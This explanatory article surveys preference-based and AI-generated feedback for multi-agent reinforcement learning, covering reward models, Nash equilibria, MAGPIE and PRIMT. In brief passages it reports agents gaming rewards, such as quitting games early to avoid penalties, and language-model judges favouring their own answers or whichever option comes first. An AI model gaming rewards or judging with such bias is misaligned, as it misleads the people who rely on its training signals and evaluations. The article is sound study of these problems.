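# Synthetic feedback and trajectory generation for multi-agent learning systems

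## Learning from comparisons and learning alongside other agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be players in a video game, robots in a warehouse, traffic lights at neighbouring junctions or language models that split a job between them. Training them requires judgments of how well they behaved and records of behaviour to learn from, and both are often scarce. Foundation models (large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as language models) can supply either. Synthetic feedback means judgments from such a model instead of a person, and trajectory generation means producing the records artificially. Researchers developed most of these techniques with a single agent, so the explanation starts there.

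### Reinforcement learning from comparisons

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard account of reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Its return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. For example, at a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late is worth 8.1. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return.

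Writing a reward function is hard outside games with a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but scrambles the egg badly. Agents have also quit games early to avoid negative rewards. But a person who can't write the formula can usually tell which of two attempts went better, and preference-based reinforcement learning builds on that ability. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups introduced it independently in 2011.

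Christiano and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks, training one agent at a time in Atari games and simulated robotics. Three processes run side by side. In the first, the policy produces trajectories by acting in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase a predicted reward. In the second, the system takes pairs of one- to two-second segments from those trajectories and shows them to a judge, who picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare. The third fits a reward model, a network that assigns a number to each step, to all the preference labels collected so far. The policy then trains on the updated model's predictions.

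What connects the numbers to the labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over segment A, and R(B) likewise. The probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 2. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the judge picks A. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same 73%. Equal totals give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. The Elo system in chess likewise predicts who wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

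Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the labels most probable. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so a surprising label changes the parameters more. People also make mistakes at a steady rate even when the answer is obvious, which the plain formula does not allow for. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a tenth of all answers are random, which lowers the predicted probability of A from 73% to 71%.

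The formula uses only totals, so a label doesn't show which step made segment A better. The reward model has to learn this from many comparisons, by detecting which kinds of step recur in the preferred segments. This gets harder as the number of agents grows. When a segment records the actions of five agents, the model also has to learn which agent's step made the difference.

The method needed little human judging. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, totaling 30 minutes to five hours per experiment, and their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues also ran experiments in which the judge was a script that always chose the segment with the higher true reward. Such scripts are common in the literature because they make experiments cheap and repeatable, but a method that learns well from a judge that is never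 wrong may do worse with people or a language model.

In AI feedback, a model compares the answers in place of a person, and the rest of the procedure, including the reward model, stays the same. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identifies Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, as the work that started the field. In this method, a language model receives a prompt, two candidate answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that is better and fits the principle more closely. Early versions determined the choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A and B. Today the judging model more commonly writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

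Model-generated preference labels are attractive largely because they are cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at about one dollar or more in 2026, and a model's at less than one cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human labels as noisy with little bias, and model labels as biased with little noise. Bias can do more harm, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons, while a reward model fits a systematic error as readily as the truth. Language models tend, for example, to favour their own answers over those of other models. Lambert concludes that human data has not gone away, and points to later work that got the best results by sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. This evidence comes from training single language models, where a judge reads two texts, which is a different task from judging the joint behaviour of a group.

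*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) skips the reward model and trains single language models directly on the comparisons. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, relative to a fixed reference model. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference model's can serve as the reward.

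### Several learners in one environment

Put a second learner into the environment and the next state no longer follows from one agent's action. The usual model for this situation is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. In the version that Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, give, it consists of

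- a number of agents N and a set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent i;
- a transition function T, the probability of each next state given the current state and the actions of all agents together;
- a reward function Rᵢ for each agent, which also depends on everyone's actions.

The agents act simultaneously, so none can wait to see what the others do. The set of their policies is the joint policy, and a joint trajectory records every agent's actions.

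When each agent has its own reward, there is no longer a single score to maximise, and two competitors cannot both win. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while all others keep theirs (a unilateral deviation). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance from equilibrium with the Nash gap. This is the difference between the best return an agent could get against the others' current policies and the return it gets now, summed over all agents.

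In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the first agent always plays rock and the second always plays paper, the second has nothing to gain by switching, but the first could raise its score from −1 to 1 by playing scissors, so the gap is 2. If both play each move a third of the time, every alternative scores 0 on average, so the gap is 0.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove that their method converges to a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than convergence to the team's best outcome. For example, two robots might each earn 10 if both take the left corridor, 1 if both take the right, and nothing if they split up. Both going right is a Nash equilibrium, because either robot would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone, even though both would earn more by going left.

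A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models teams like the two robots. Unlike in the Markov game above, all agents receive one shared reward, and each sees only part of the state. Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that an agent in this position generally does better if its policy uses its whole history of observations and actions, since a single observation may leave out something important.

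Basing actions on observation histories makes the number of possible policies enormous. Amato counts one agent's possible deterministic policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observation histories. With two agents, two actions and two possible observations each, and an episode of four steps, each agent has 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536, policies, and there are about 4.3 billion joint policies. A fifth step raises the number of joint policies to roughly 18 billion billion. Nobody solves realistic cases exactly, so practical methods search for a joint policy that is good enough.

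The shared reward also reinforces some unhelpful actions. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources on a grid for a common score. One sees a resource but walks away from it just as its partner picks up another. The score rises, so the first agent's learning algorithm reinforces walking away.

A further difficulty appears in Markov games and Dec-POMDPs alike: each agent's world changes while it learns, even if the rules of the environment stay fixed. From the position of agent i, the chance of reaching state s′ after its action aᵢ is an average over whatever the others might do:

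Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents, π₋ᵢ for their policies, and the sum runs over every combination of their actions. T stays fixed, but the other agents are also learning, so π₋ᵢ changes with every update, and Pᵢ changes with it. The same action in the same state starts to have different results. This is called non-stationarity. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates it with two learners playing repeated rock-paper-scissors. One shifts towards paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts to that, and the cycle may continue indefinitely.

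Convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms assume a fixed environment, so they no longer apply when several agents learn at once. An agent that treats the others as part of a fixed environment may never converge, although *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, adds that such independent learners sometimes do well enough in practice. Old records also become less useful, because they show partners behaving in ways they no longer do. In preference learning, the reward model changes too as labels arrive. Christiano and colleagues chose their learning algorithms partly for robustness to this, even though they had only one agent to train. A group that learns from comparisons while they are still coming in has to cope with both kinds of change.

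The most common response is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the full state and every agent's actions and policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the training as typically taking place in a simulator. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, calls this approach the dominant coordination model in current research. Amato finds the concept "quite vague" and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it.

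Centralised training with decentralised execution takes two main forms. One trains a central critic, a network that estimates the value of all agents' joint behaviour, and uses its estimates to improve each agent's separate policy. Because the critic takes in everyone's actions, a change in one agent's behaviour no longer appears as an unexplained change in the environment. The other form learns a value function for each agent and combines them into a joint value. The simplest version, the value decomposition network, adds them up, so the team's total is highest when each agent picks the action with the highest value of its own.

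Synthetic feedback fits this arrangement well because the judge and the reward model are needed only during training, when whole joint trajectories are available. Both can be as large and slow as the budget allows.

### Where the subject comes from

The combination of model-made judgments with model-made trajectories comes from robotics. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model and a vision-language model, rather than people, to label pairs of trajectories, and used the language model to generate more trajectories to compare. Wang and colleagues evaluated it on eight simulated tasks with one robot each and on a physical robot arm. They suggested multi-agent settings for future work.

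By then, preference learning for several agents was already a separate line of research. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they "initiate the study" of it. *O-MAPL* (2025) lists their paper and another 2024 paper, by Kang and colleagues, among what it calls only a few such studies. Zhang and colleagues asked which joint trajectories a fixed dataset must contain for a learner to find a Nash equilibrium. In their theory, the preference labels come from a mathematical model. Each agent has its own label for each pair of joint trajectories, drawn from a hidden reward using the Bradley–Terry formula. *O-MAPL* also works from a fixed dataset but trains the agents' policies directly on the preferences, with no explicit reward model.

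In 2026 Mu and colleagues divided existing methods into those that use judgments of the whole team and those that compare agents with each other. They proposed using a separate judge for each agent instead, and noted that the judge can be an automated script or a rule of thumb. A foundation model could also serve as the judge.

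## What a preference compares when agents affect one another

When a judge prefers one trajectory of a single agent to another, the label means that the agent did better. With two agents, the same label could mean that the pair did better, that the first agent got more for itself, or that the first agent played its part well while the second played its part badly. A reward model will fit any of these, and agents trained on it can learn opposite behaviors depending on which meaning it fits.

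In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each outcome is a joint trajectory one step long.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Payoff of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the first defects | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the second defects | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

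### Four kinds of preference

A team preference ranks joint trajectories by how well the group did. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues learn from such labels in *Decoding Global Preferences*. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets them by comparing the total rewards of two episodes, and also uses a language model where the trajectories have features it can interpret. If the judge goes by total payoff, mutual cooperation ranks first and mutual defection last. Under a reward model that learns these totals, both agents learn to cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 4 to 6 if the other agent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if it defects.

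When a judge compares two team trajectories, every agent may have behaved differently in them, so the label is hard to use for any one agent. Suppose the judge prefers "only the first defects" (total 4) to "both defect" (total 2). The total is higher only because the second agent cooperated, but the preferred trajectory also includes the first agent's defection. A learner that credited both agents would reinforce that defection. Team labels are also hard for the judge to give. Mu and colleagues give the example of a team battle game, where a person has to weigh attackers, defenders and supporters at once.

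With own-outcome preferences, the judge labels each agent separately, looking only at how that agent fared. Zhang and colleagues use labels like these. The first agent ranks defecting alone highest (4), followed by mutual cooperation (3), mutual defection (1) and cooperating alone (0). Defecting gives an agent 1 more whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, although both rank mutual cooperation higher. The Nash gap is 2 at mutual cooperation and 0 at mutual defection. The labels are already accurate, so improving their accuracy wouldn't help.

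The pairs shown to the judge determine what a learner can infer from the preference labels. In a prisoner's dilemma, if the judge only compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, both agents' labels favour the cooperative trajectory. A learner that ignores the change in the partner's action would then wrongly infer that cooperating raises an agent's own payoff. Only pairs in which the partner's action stays the same reveal the gain from defecting.

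A contribution preference ranks trajectories by how well one agent contributed to a shared goal. If the goal is the total payoff, an agent that defects alone contributes poorly even though it gets the highest individual payoff in the table, because cooperating would have raised the total from 4 to 6. To see this, the judge has to imagine that agent acting differently while the other agent's behaviour stays fixed. The resulting label applies directly to one agent's policy, which is what the learner needs, but the judge has to estimate an outcome that never happened.

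The remaining kind of preference compares agents with each other inside one trajectory. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) applies it to five simulated unmanned boats defending an area against five intruders. The judge sorts the defending boats in an episode into good and poor, and every good boat counts as preferred to every poor one. Three good boats and two poor ones therefore yield six comparisons from a single episode. The boats being compared faced the same intruders and the same luck, so neither can explain why some were judged better.

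Kim and colleagues trained each reward model on 10,000 episodes, using preference labels from a script that ChatGPT had written. When the rule was to stay inside a circle, reward models trained on team-level and agent-level labels both predicted preferences with 99.9% accuracy. Agent-level labels gave better results when the rule concerned how the boats related to each other. Accuracy was 80.6% with team-level labels and 99.3% with agent-level labels when the rule was to avoid crossing another boat's path dangerously, and 84.0% and 94.7% when it was to match boats to intruders one to one. As with other scripted judges, though, the labels contained no human error.

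Comparing agents within one trajectory can't show whether the episode went well. If all five boats are good, or all five poor, the episode yields no preference pairs to learn from. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two agents tie under both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so comparing them can't distinguish the best combined payoff from the worst. Kim and colleagues kept the original task reward alongside the learned one, which supplies the missing information. *DPM* combines comparisons between agents with ordinary comparisons of trajectories. Mu and colleagues object that ranking agents against each other assumes they do similar jobs. It makes little sense to ask whether an agent that gives directions did better than the one that follows them.

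### The judge's instruction sets the standard of fairness

"How well the group did" is still ambiguous. If only the first agent defects, the total payoff is 4 and the worst-off agent gets 0. If both defect, the total is 2 and each agent gets 1. A judge that compares totals would rank the first outcome higher, while one that compares the worst-off agent's payoff would rank the second higher. Both have the facts right, and the game doesn't determine which one to follow. Whoever writes the judge's instruction decides, perhaps without noticing, how much one agent may lose to raise the total.

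The choice also affects the agents' incentives. If both agents receive the total as their reward, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If both receive the worst-off agent's payoff, mutual cooperation is still best at 3, but an agent that switches to cooperation alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and agents that start there and learn separately may never leave it.

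In an early test of language models as judges of such games, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, gave GPT-3 the four outcomes of a two-player game and asked which satisfied a named standard. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and three other classics. With the payoffs in the table, the four standards they used pick out different sets:

- total welfare, the greatest sum, selects mutual cooperation;
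- equality selects mutual cooperation and mutual defection;
- Rawlsian fairness, the best result for the worst-off, selects mutual cooperation;
- Pareto-optimality, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, selects everything except mutual defection.

An instruction to be "fair", meaning equal, would reward mutual defection as highly as mutual cooperation, and one to choose Pareto-efficient outcomes would reward exploiting the other player.

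GPT-3's labels were right 61% of the time on average when the prompt named a standard, against 19% when it did not. An answer counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome. Learners trained on the labels reached a correct outcome in 88% of cases, against 54% without a standard. They did so every time for total welfare and equality, and 75% of the time for the other two standards. GPT-3 also got the definition of Rawlsian fairness only partly right. GPT-3 is several generations old, and today's models should handle a table of four outcomes easily, but they would still have to use whichever standard the prompt contained.

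Kwon and colleagues also trained a single agent, Alice, to divide objects with a fixed partner, Bob. GPT-3 judged Alice's style from three example negotiations, each with a short explanation. On average, Alice finished 2.92 points ahead of Bob when trained to be competitive and 2.95 points behind when trained to be a push-over. With the same game and judge, changing the examples shifted Alice's average margin by almost six points.

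### MAGPIE: a judge for each agent

Mu and colleagues' method, MAGPIE, has the most developed theory of contribution preferences. A separate judge for each agent compares two trajectory segments and picks the one in which that agent contributed more to the common goal. No judge has to rate every agent, and the agents can have different roles.

The theory starts from an idealised procedure:

1. Begin with any joint policy.
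2. Choose one agent, keep the others' policies fixed, and try an alternative policy for it.
3. Generate one segment with the old policy and one with the alternative. If the agent's judge prefers the second, adopt the alternative.
4. Go through the agents in turn, and stop when no judge approves any further change.

Mu and colleagues prove that the procedure ends in a Nash equilibrium if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the segments are long enough. They assume that the judges' labels are symmetric, so preferring A to B rules out preferring B to A; consistent, so the same sequence always gets the same verdict; and transitive, so a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also assume that a true, bounded global reward exists, and that an agent's judge approves a change exactly when it raises the team's expected return.

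Under these assumptions, every change that a judge approves raises the team's return, so the procedure cannot revisit an earlier joint policy. Because there are finitely many joint policies, it must eventually stop. At that point, no agent can raise the return by changing only its own policy, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game with that shared reward.

The theory depends mostly on the assumption that each judge's approval tracks the team's expected return. A judge who watches one agent must know whether the whole team is better off, and must know it from a sample of play, where luck could make a worse policy look better. In the theory, each judge therefore evaluates the team implicitly, although the appeal of separate judges was that none of them would have to.

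In a coordination game like that of the two robots in the corridors, the procedure can stop short of the best outcome. Two agents each choose A or B. The team gets 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If both start with B, the first agent's judge compares (A,B), worth 0, with (B,B), worth 6, and rejects the change. The second agent's judge rejects (B,A) for the same reason, so the procedure stops at 6 even though both judges were correct. If the agents start at (A,B), the result depends on who moves first. The first agent would switch to B, and the procedure would stop at 6, while the second would switch to A and reach 10. If the first agent always moves first, two of the four possible starting points end at 6.

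Learners that change their policies gradually have somewhat better odds of settling on A. If the partner chooses A with probability q, choosing A earns 10q on average and choosing B earns 6(1 − q), so A is better once q exceeds 0.375. A pair that starts out choosing at random would therefore drift towards A, but a pair already in the habit of choosing B would not.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depends on which global reward the judges use. If it is the total payoff, each judge approves cooperation, and the procedure reaches mutual cooperation from any starting point. If it is the payoff of the worst-off agent, the procedure can stop at mutual defection. The theorem covers both results because it applies to the game in which the agents share the global reward. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of that game, even though each agent could still raise its own payoff by defecting.

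#### From separate judges to one reward

No judge could review every possible policy, so the practical version of MAGPIE fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to each judge's labels. It then gives the sum of the models' outputs to an ordinary multi-agent algorithm as the team's reward. Mu and colleagues call this monotonic aggregation, meaning that the team's reward rises if one agent's reward rises and the others stay the same.

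MAGPIE argues that under monotonic aggregation, individual improvement automatically serves the team. This assumes that the other agents' rewards stay the same, which they rarely do. If the individual rewards are the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects from mutual cooperation gains 1 and its partner loses 3, so their sum, a monotonic aggregate, falls by 2. To rule this out, MAGPIE needs the further assumption that when a judge prefers a change, the judge's agent gains more than all the other agents together lose. Contribution judges that consider teammates may satisfy this condition, but own-outcome judges would violate it exactly when agents' interests conflict. To encourage the condition, training penalises a reward model when a segment its judge preferred has a lower predicted total for the team.

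With these assumptions and perfectly learned reward models, any joint policy that maximises the sum is a Nash equilibrium of the true reward. With imperfect models, it is an approximate equilibrium in which an agent can gain at most 2nε / (1 − γ) by deviating, where n is the number of agents, ε the largest error in any reward model at a single step, and γ the discount factor. For three agents, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 6. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

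That result assumes an algorithm that finds the maximum. Mu and colleagues prove convergence to it only for a simplified case, in which the value of a joint action is the sum of separate values for each agent's action. The coordination game doesn't fit this case, because its values for (A,A) and (B,B) add up to 16 while those for (A,B) and (B,A) add up to 0, and a sum of separate values would make the two totals equal. The convergence proof therefore doesn't cover problems like this one, in which a team can get stuck on its second-best joint action.

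#### What the experiments tested

All the experiments had several agents, and scripts supplied all the labels. Three tasks came from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a standard set of small simulations. In one, agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. In another, a stationary speaker tells a moving listener where to go. In the third, two agents must each reach their own landmark with only part of the information. The fourth task simulated a three-stage phone factory, where one agent per stage chose how fast to work.

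The learning algorithm was QMIX, a value-decomposition method that combines the agents' values so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Mu and colleagues compared MAGPIE with QMIX trained on the true task reward. Over five runs, the two reached similar returns, though MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly in the landmark-covering task and finished marginally lower. In that task, MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX with three to six agents. MAGPIE took 15.44 hours to train, compared with 15.38 for QMIX on the true reward.

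These results show that separate reward models can be learned from comparisons and added up without losing much. They are weaker evidence on whether MAGPIE removes the need to design rewards, because the scripts were themselves carefully designed. In the factory, the task reward counted finished phones, overflowing buffers and energy use. The script for the first stage scored throughput, overflow at its own stage and the next, and energy use. Someone had to write a scoring rule for every role, although the learner saw only the resulting comparisons and not the scores.

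The segments were also much shorter than the first theorem calls for. Mu and colleagues' formula for a sufficient length gives 528 steps when the discount factor is 0.99, rewards are between −1 and 1, and the segments' returns differ by at least 1. The experiments used between 3 and 20 steps. Mu and colleagues point out that the practical algorithm relies on their later theorems, which don't set a minimum length. The algorithm also takes its pairs from stored play in which all the agents may have changed, whereas the idealised procedure changes one agent at a time.

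MAGPIE beat two methods that learn from team preferences, including Zhu and colleagues' transformer model. But whenever the individual agents' labels conflicted, the script gave these methods a random team label to imitate an overloaded human judge. Applied to own-outcome labels in the prisoner's dilemma, this rule would randomise five of the six possible comparisons, because the agents agree only that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. A team judge who could add up payoffs would get all of them right. The comparison therefore shows that MAGPIE does better than methods that receive random labels whenever agents disagree, but it doesn't show how MAGPIE would do against methods that receive a competent team judge's labels.

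### Individual preferences under a fixed team preference

In research on agents with several objectives, a "preference" is a set of weights, such as 70% on finishing the task and 30% on saving energy, rather than a comparison of trajectories. This work is relevant here because it separates the standard for judging the team from the priorities that guide each member.

Giving every agent the team's weights can make the team do worse. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two self-driving cars at a crossing without signals. If both put speed first, they may crash, and if both put safety first, they may both wait. It works better if one leans towards yielding and the other towards going. Each choice of weights creates a game with its own equilibria, and these need not be the best result for the team.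 The paper's method therefore learns the agents' weights as well as their policies, and pushes the weights apart. The paper proves that this diversity speeds up the team's improvement, provided each agent leans towards the objectives through which it helps the team most.

In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann kept the team's weights on the objectives fixed and let each agent learn its own. For each objective, the algorithm estimates how much an agent's action changed the team's result compared with the agent's other options, holding everyone else's actions fixed. The agent's own weights combine these estimates into one learning signal, which updates its policy. The algorithm then runs the updated policies, scores them by the team's weights, and shifts each agent's weights in the direction that would have raised the score.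 An agent can therefore give energy more weight than the team does if that improves the team's score. Each agent has one set of weights in the static version, while in the dynamic version its weights change from moment to moment depending on what it has observed.

Xia and Herrmann tested this on four simulated tasks with two or three agents and hand-written rewards for task success and energy use. They measured the quality of the whole range of trade-offs by its hypervolume, where higher is better. The dynamic version scored highest on all four tasks. Its lead over the same algorithm without learned weights was small:

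| Task | Without learned weights | Static weights | Dynamic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 1570 ± 9 | 1581 ± 30 | 1595 ± 20 |
| Forming a circle | 2179 ± 23 | 2187 ± 8 | 2196 ± 16 |
| Forming a line | 1959 ± 26 | 1957 ± 22 | 1966 ± 24 |
| Communicating targets | 2567 ± 22 | 2587 ± 28 | 2587 ± 28 |

The idea is sensible, but the evidence that it helps is still weak. The gains range from 0.4% to 1.6%, and most are no larger than the variation between the three runs on each task. Most of the improvement over the simpler baselines came from estimating each agent's effect on each objective. The agents' weights diverged during training, but Xia and Herrmann say they can't connect particular weights with particular roles on their tasks.

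### Adding up preferences that conflict

When agents have separate labels and the system needs one reward, someone has to combine them. Adding up the reward models, as MAGPIE does, treats one unit of one agent's reward as equal to one unit of another's, and comparisons give little reason to assume this. In the prisoner's dilemma, multiplying the first agent's payoffs by a positive number w leaves its ranking of the outcomes unchanged. The summed reward is then 3w + 3 for mutual cooperation and 4w when only the first agent defects, so once w is greater than 3, the total is higher when the first agent exploits the second than when both cooperate.

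The scale of the rewards in a fitted Bradley–Terry model depends on how consistent the judge is. A judge who picks the better segment 99% of the time produces larger reward gaps than one who picks it 73% of the time, so the agent with the more consistent judge carries more weight when the agents' rewards are summed. Mu and colleagues prove that each reward model recovers its judge's standard up to an unknown scale and offset, but their theorem about the sum assumes the same scale for every agent. That assumption won't hold without some correction if the judges differ in consistency, as a script and a language model might.

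*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) combines preferences with the Nash welfare function, which multiplies the parties' utilities. Its setting is several people judging a single agent, and the theory extends to preferences over whole trajectories. Multiplication solves the problem of scale, since doubling one party's utility doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma, the product is 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for either one-sided defection, the same order as judging by the worst-off. But the ranking depends on where zero lies, so deciding what is fair now requires deciding where to put zero. Adding 1 to every payoff changes the products to 16 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 5 for either one-sided defection, which puts one-sided defection above mutual defection.

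Voting avoids both problems because it uses only the rankings, but it can produce cycles. Suppose three agents rank the joint trajectories X, Y and Z. The first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. By majority, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, so the group's preferences are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent. No reward model can represent this cycle, since it would have to give X a higher reward than Y, Y a higher reward than Z, and Z a higher reward than X. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three the same reward. MAGPIE's proof would also fail with labels like these, and its procedure could cycle forever.

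*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward with a preference model, which takes in two answers together and predicts which one the judge would choose. This lets it represent a cycle. Apart from a penalty for straying too far from the original model, training then looks for a policy that the judge prefers at least half the time over any rival. In the example with three trajectories, choosing each a third of the time achieves this. The solution is a Nash equilibrium between two candidate policies that compete for the judge's approval, not between agents in an environment.

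Ye and colleagues worked with single language models. On reasoning questions, their preference model picked the better answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry model trained from the same starting point on the same data. On chat and safety questions, the two models were within two percentage points. These results support comparing answers side by side, but they don't show that cycles in preferences caused the difference, because reasoning answers may be easier to check against each other.

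Individual language models can also be inconsistent as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's comparisons of texts from different models. The cycles were more common when those models were closer in quality, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier attempts with six different prompts had helped little, and proposes filtering the data that trains the judge. Both GPT models are old, and the comparisons involved single texts, so the rates may not carry over to current judges of group behaviour. The pattern still matters for training because successive joint policies become more alike as agents improve, so the judge faces more of the close comparisons on which these models were least consistent.

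### People whom no label represents

All of these methods combine the interests of the agents, or of the people who speak for them, but others may be affected too. For example, the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma might set prices for competing shops, where cooperating means keeping prices high. If customers lose 5 when both prices are high and nothing otherwise, the totals including customers are 1, 4, 4 and 2, so mutual cooperation goes from the best outcome to the worst. A team judge, a contribution judge and a cycle-proof preference model would all still recommend it if their standard covers only the two shops.

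Mu and colleagues use "negative externalities", an economist's term for harm to third parties, to mean harm to other agents on the team. In Kwon and colleagues' negotiation study, ten people each chose a style for their own agent, and four chose styles such as stubborn or competitive. Kwon and colleagues did not ask what the other side would have wanted.

Designers can instruct a judge to consider effects on outsiders, and in a system with several objectives, they can include those effects in the team's weights. Someone then has to decide how much a customer's loss counts against a shop's gain, which is the same problem of scale with more parties. The judge also needs information about the loss, so if the designers left customers out of the environment's state, no instruction can make the label reflect it.

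## How foundation models judge the behaviour of a group

For a foundation model to judge a robot or a battle, someone has to turn the recorded behaviour into text or pictures, ask the model for a comparison, and decide whether the answer is reliable enough to train on. Wang and colleagues describe each step in detail for their robotics system, PRIMT, which they tested with one robot at a time.

### From a recording to a label

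PRIMT uses a language model and a vision-language model to judge each pair of trajectories. GPT-4o served as both in the main experiments. The language model receives the robot's measurements as text, with one sequence for each quantity, such as the height of the gripper over time. The vision-language model receives still images, or key frames, chosen by three filters. The first finds moments when the robot almost stops, which often mark the end of a subtask. The second compares the movement with a smoothed version of itself and keeps the frames where the two differ most. The third divides the trajectory into phases with different patterns of movement and keeps the frames at the boundaries. PRIMT also includes the first and last frames, for a total of 10 to 20 images in a simple manipulation task.

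Each judge misses differences that the other detects. In a door-opening task, the language model rated two attempts equal, although in one of them the gripper had moved towards the hinge side of the door. The vision-language model could not rank two failed attempts that ended in similar positions, although the measurements showed that the gripper had moved steadily towards the handle in only one of them.

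The prompt describes the task in a line and sets out three steps. The judge analyses how well each trajectory achieves the goal, picks the better one or answers "undecided", and then checks its choice and states a confidence between 0 and 1. PRIMT repeats the query several times, randomly changing which trajectory comes first, and takes the most common answer. It then calculates a confidence for that answer:

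C = α × (mean stated confidence of the votes for the winning answer) + (1 − α) × (share of votes for the winning answer)

The weight α is usually 0.5. Suppose four of five votes agree, with a mean stated confidence of 0.9. Then C = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. If only three votes agree and the mean stated confidence is the same, C falls to 0.75.

PRIMT changes the order of the trajectories because language models sometimes favour an option for its position in the prompt. Random changes only partly solve this. If a judge always picks the first trajectory and states a confidence of 0.9, five queries in random order will split its votes 3–2 for 62.5% of pairs, 4–1 for 31.25% and 5–0 for the rest. The formula then gives this judge a confidence of at least 0.75 for every pair, and 0.85 or more for over a third of them. With an even number of queries, half in each order, the judge's votes would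 tie and expose the problem. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the order changed an answer, so it is unclear how much the swapping helped.

### When the language and vision models disagree

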